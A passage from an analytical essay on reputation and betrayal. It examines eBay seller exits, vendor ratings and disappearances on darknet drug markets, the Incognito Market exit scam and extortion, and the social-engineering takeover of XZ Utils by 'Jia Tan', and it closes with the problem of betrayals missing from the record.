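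They also tried to predict "opportunistic" exits, defined as those where the share of negatives in the last 25 ratings was more than twice the seller's career average. This threshold is so low that a single complaint is enough for a seller with an average of 1.6 per cent. Even if her chance of a complaint never changed, she would have a one-in-three chance of getting at least one in her last 25 ratings and being classed as opportunistic.

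The order of events would help to separate the explanations. A seller planning to run off with payments has reason to keep sales high until the last day, and the complaints should mostly be about goods that never arrived. If the seller had bad luck instead, complaints should come first and sales should shrink before the seller gives up. The 104 accounts that no longer existed, which the comparison of final ratings had to leave out, would be especially interesting because serious fraud is one reason an account might vanish.

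Depending on the product, between 22 and 38 per cent of sellers earned most of their first 20 ratings as buyers and later switched to selling. A buyer gets good ratings mainly by paying promptly, so this could be an easy way to acquire a reputation worth exploiting. Honest sellers could also follow this path, such as a collector who starts selling spare toys. The working paper gives no sign that switchers were worse sellers. Its estimates link switching to more positive ratings and fewer negative ones, although its text describes the relationship the other way round.

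### Drug sellers who disappear

A cheated eBay customer could in principle go to the police, but a cheated buyer on an anonymous online market, where most sales are of illegal drugs, has no legal remedy and doesn't know who the seller is. The seller may also have the buyer's address and can leak it if the buyer complains. If reputation alone can keep people honest, there should be evidence of it in these markets.

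Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied eight such markets that operated at various times between 2011 and 2023. Their data cover about 16,000 seller accounts and four million ratings. They treated a seller as having disappeared in the week of the last rated sale, unless that sale came in the market's final two weeks. They estimated how the risk of disappearing varied with a seller's average rating on a five-point scale, controlling for the type of goods, presence on other markets and total revenue.

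| Market | Sellers | Change in risk of disappearing for each extra rating point |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2,336 | −50% |
| Pandora | 459 | −31% (could be chance) |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 1,202 | −49% |
| Agora | 1,961 | −39% |
| Evolution | 2,352 | −42% |
| AlphaBay | 6,101 | −33% |
| Hansa | 1,309 | −50% |
| Nemesis | 372 | −64% |

Sellers with better ratings lasted longer in all eight markets, and the result is statistically clear in seven. Cuevas and Christin conclude that ratings gradually push out poor sellers.

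However, the averages include ratings from the end of each seller's career. If a seller cheats his last fifty customers and vanishes, their complaints lower his average, and the analysis then links that low average to his disappearance. Some of the relationship may therefore reflect what sellers did just before they left, which no customer could have known in time.

Cuevas and Christin also tested whether current ratings can identify the sellers who will be gone within one to three months, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. Ratings predicted this poorly. At each point in a market's life, the lowest-rated fifth of sellers mostly lasted only slightly longer or shorter than expected for a random group, with a small tendency to leave sooner. A computer model that also used revenue and product listings picked out a group that left sooner still, but it was bad at predicting individual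 departures, partly because few sellers leave in any given month.

A patient deceiver would produce this combination, since his ratings stay high until it is too late to use them, but so would a seller who is arrested, retires or moves to another market. Cuevas and Christin note that many departures are harmless. The data record only that sales stopped, so we can't tell from the failure to predict departures how many of them were betrayals.

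One of their calculations shows how slowly an average rating reacts to bad reviews. To find out what it would take to ruin a seller's reputation with fake reviews, they looked at a leading seller on Nemesis who had an average of 4.99 from 742 reviews. Lowering that average by one point would take roughly 250 one-star reviews. The same is true of genuine reviews, so the seller could have cheated about 250 customers in a row before his average fell to 4. Trust decay tries to solve this problem.

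Buyers also warned each other on discussion forums. Cuevas and Christin examined more than 15,000 forum posts and comments that might concern sellers on Hansa. Sellers with a favourable mention had a 30 per cent lower risk of disappearing, but an unfavourable mention made no clear difference. Other users often disputed complaints, and people complain publicly only about sellers who are already fairly well known. The study measured how long sellers survived, so it could have missed warnings that put off some buyers without driving the seller out.

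Users had even less chance of spotting a change in who ran the market. Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa in 2017 and kept running it under its old name. The takeover is a real example of the hidden replacement in Phelan's model. When AlphaBay closed that summer, about 5,000 users a day moved to Hansa. This growth is weak evidence of how carefully the newcomers judged Hansa, because they had just lost their usual market and needed another quickly.

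### Holding the money

Most of these markets offer escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In the running example, escrow removes the trusted party's gain from betrayal, because a seller who doesn't ship the goods isn't paid. Escrow can therefore work even on a seller's last day. eBay offered it too, but customers used it for only a small fraction of sales, according to the 2006 working paper.

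Some drug sellers ask for payment before delivery instead of using escrow. The price difference between the two may be a measure of buyers' distrust. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a delivery protected by escrow but only $95 in advance, and that escrow would refund him in full if nothing came. He then behaves as if he sees a 5 per cent chance of being cheated. A real price gap would be harder to interpret. It will understate how much buyers fear an ordinary seller if the market lets only its most trusted sellers take payment in advance, and overstate that fear if sellers give a discount to get their money sooner.

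Escrow also requires somebody to hold the money, and on the drug markets this is the site's anonymous operator. Buyers and sellers no longer need to trust each other, but they must both trust the operator, who holds more money as the market grows.

### Incognito Market

Incognito Market opened in October 2020 and took a 5 per cent commission on every sale. *Incognito Market*, by Arantes, Schilke and Rossman, describes how the market won users' confidence. It held payments in escrow, published customer ratings, checked sellers before admitting them and settled disputes. It also looked like an ordinary shopping site, and by early 2024 it had been running for more than three years, which gave users another reason to trust it.

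On 19 February 2024 the site largely stopped letting users withdraw their money but kept accepting deposits. Its operator, known as Pharaoh, blamed a system update and said the problems would be brief. The administrator of Dread, a forum popular with drug-market users, then called the situation an exit scam and told people to stop depositing. He also said Pharaoh had offered him a bribe to delete posts about the market.

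Those weeks were the most dangerous time for customers who still believed Pharaoh's explanation that withdrawals were only delayed. They could still pay money in, and the market's long record made the excuse more believable.

Pharaoh then used the market's records against its users. In March, the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2024) reported that he was demanding between $100 and $20,000 from each seller, depending on the seller's rank, and threatening to publish details of 557,000 orders if they refused. Incognito had offered to encrypt messages automatically and delete them after a time. According to Pharaoh, it had deleted nothing, and many users had relied on the site's encryption instead of their own. If so, the market had been breaking one of its promises for years while its record on payments looked good.

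Users now had to decide whether to trust Pharaoh again. Those who paid could not check that he had deleted the files, and they had no future business to withhold if he hadn't. A public list showed which sellers had supposedly paid. On 1 April he announced that it had all been an April Fool's joke and that the data was gone, which nobody could verify either.

He turned out to be Rui-Siang Lin, a Taiwanese programmer in his early twenties. The Record reported in *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market* that police arrested him in May 2024 at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York while he was changing planes. He pleaded guilty that December. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his 30-year sentence in February 2026 in *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*. The judge also ordered him to forfeit about $105 million,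 roughly the value of all the drugs sold on the site.

Prosecutors put the theft at $1 million or more. Krebs on Security had reported that users could not withdraw "millions". The amount affects why Lin might have done it. Arantes and colleagues report that sales had reached $5 million a month by June 2023, so commission would have brought in about $250,000 a month. Stealing $1 million would have equalled only four months' commission. By the reasoning used for the endless game, it would pay only if he thought there was at least a 25 per cent chance each month that the market would end anyway. If he took $5 million, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Running costs and income from the extortion would make leaving attractive at somewhat lower risks.

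An operator who expects the police could easily hold such beliefs, but the timing may have other explanations. Arantes and colleagues point out that Bitcoin was reaching a record price, which made users' deposits more valuable. The enemy in Sobel's model also waits for a decision important enough to justify lying. Lin may have planned to steal from the beginning, or he may have run the market for its commission until an unusually good opportunity to steal arose. The court record does not show which, and he would have built the same escrow system and rating pages in either case.

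Lin's sentence is poor evidence that courts can enforce trust in such markets. He was convicted of conspiring to sell drugs, laundering money and conspiring to sell mislabelled medicine, and he would have faced those charges even if he had returned every deposit. An operator who expects decades in prison however he treats his customers has no legal reason to treat them well.

Brett Johnson, a former cybercriminal, told Krebs on Security that "ALL of them are Exit Scams" unless the police shut them down first. Readers commenting under the article disagreed. One said Dream Market and Tor Market had closed with notice and let users withdraw their money. Johnson's claim is hard to test on the markets that police shut down, because nobody knows what their operators would have done later.

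### The volunteer who took over XZ Utils

Sellers build a good record by completing sales, while contributors to volunteer software projects earn trust by doing useful work and are rewarded with more control over the project. XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files, is part of most versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it almost alone.

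The project's public mailing list and release history show how a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust. Jia Tan sent a small first change in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. In the spring of 2022, accounts with little other history began to complain on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else take over. Collin replied in June that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the software.

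In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many computers. Jia Tan and another little-known account urged Linux distributors to adopt the new versions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in running the project, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most of the systems that use the software.

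Collin had increased the stakes gradually, much as the models of starting small recommend. He saw minor changes, then a long run of larger ones, before he shared control. The approach failed because the last step was far bigger than the others. Permission to publish a new version gave Jia Tan access, in effect, to every computer that would install it. Small steps can't expose a deceiver who is waiting for a prize of that size.

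The complaints on the mailing list also gave the maintainer more to lose by being cautious. A tired maintainer who believes that users are losing patience gains more from accepting help and has less time to check it. The complaining accounts' sparse histories and convenient timing suggest, but don't prove, that the people behind Jia Tan controlled them too. If so, they were changing the truster's incentives while Jia Tan built a track record.

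In the running example, the truster bears the loss from betrayal. Here Collin decided whom to trust and got help with his workload, but most of the harm would have fallen on people who had never heard of him. Even a careful maintainer who weighs only the effect on the project will therefore accept a lower chance of honesty than its users would want. Some of those users were large companies that could have paid for an independent check.

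The whole 28 months may have been a single plan. The pressure on Collin in 2022 makes early planning likely, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for hiding a backdoor. But the public messages don't establish who was behind the name, or whether the same person used it throughout. An honest contributor could have sold the account or lost control of it, in which case the early work was genuine. There is far more evidence here than in the eBay case, but it still doesn't show when betrayal became the aim.

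### Betrayals missing from the record

Incognito Market and XZ Utils are well known because the betrayals came to light. Every famous case of this kind includes a long period of good behaviour, since without it there would have been no trust to exploit. A truster can therefore learn almost nothing from these cases about how worried to be when he sees a long period of good behaviour.

Suppose 10,000 volunteers have each taken over a software project after two years of useful work, and five of them did so to sabotage it. All 10,000 have the same impressive record as Jia Tan, so rejecting everyone with that record would turn away about 2,000 honest people for each saboteur. These figures are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones. To estimate the risk, a researcher would have to start with everyone who reached that position and find out how they behaved afterwards.

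Even then, the most skilful deceivers might look honest. If only one saboteur in five is caught, the recorded rate of sabotage is a fifth of the true rate. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed a login, and a better-made one might have gone unnoticed for years. On eBay, more than half of sales received no rating, so a seller who mostly cheated customers who didn't complain would have kept a good record.

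Some would-be deceivers are also stopped before they betray anyone. When police close a drug market, its sellers' careers end on the same day, and Cuevas and Christin correctly treat those still active as cases whose natural end is unknown. Some of these sellers may have been a month away from stealing their customers' money. The same problem applies to the operators of the seized markets, and there are too few of them for statistics to help.

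Market closures announced publicly in advance would provide a better test, because every seller learns the final date at once, for reasons unrelated to his own luck or health. If complaints about missing goods then rose sharply against sellers with excellent records, but rose less where escrow protected the buyer, bad luck would be a poor explanation. A researcher would also need to know which sellers could take their names and ratings to another market, since they would still have a reputation to protect.
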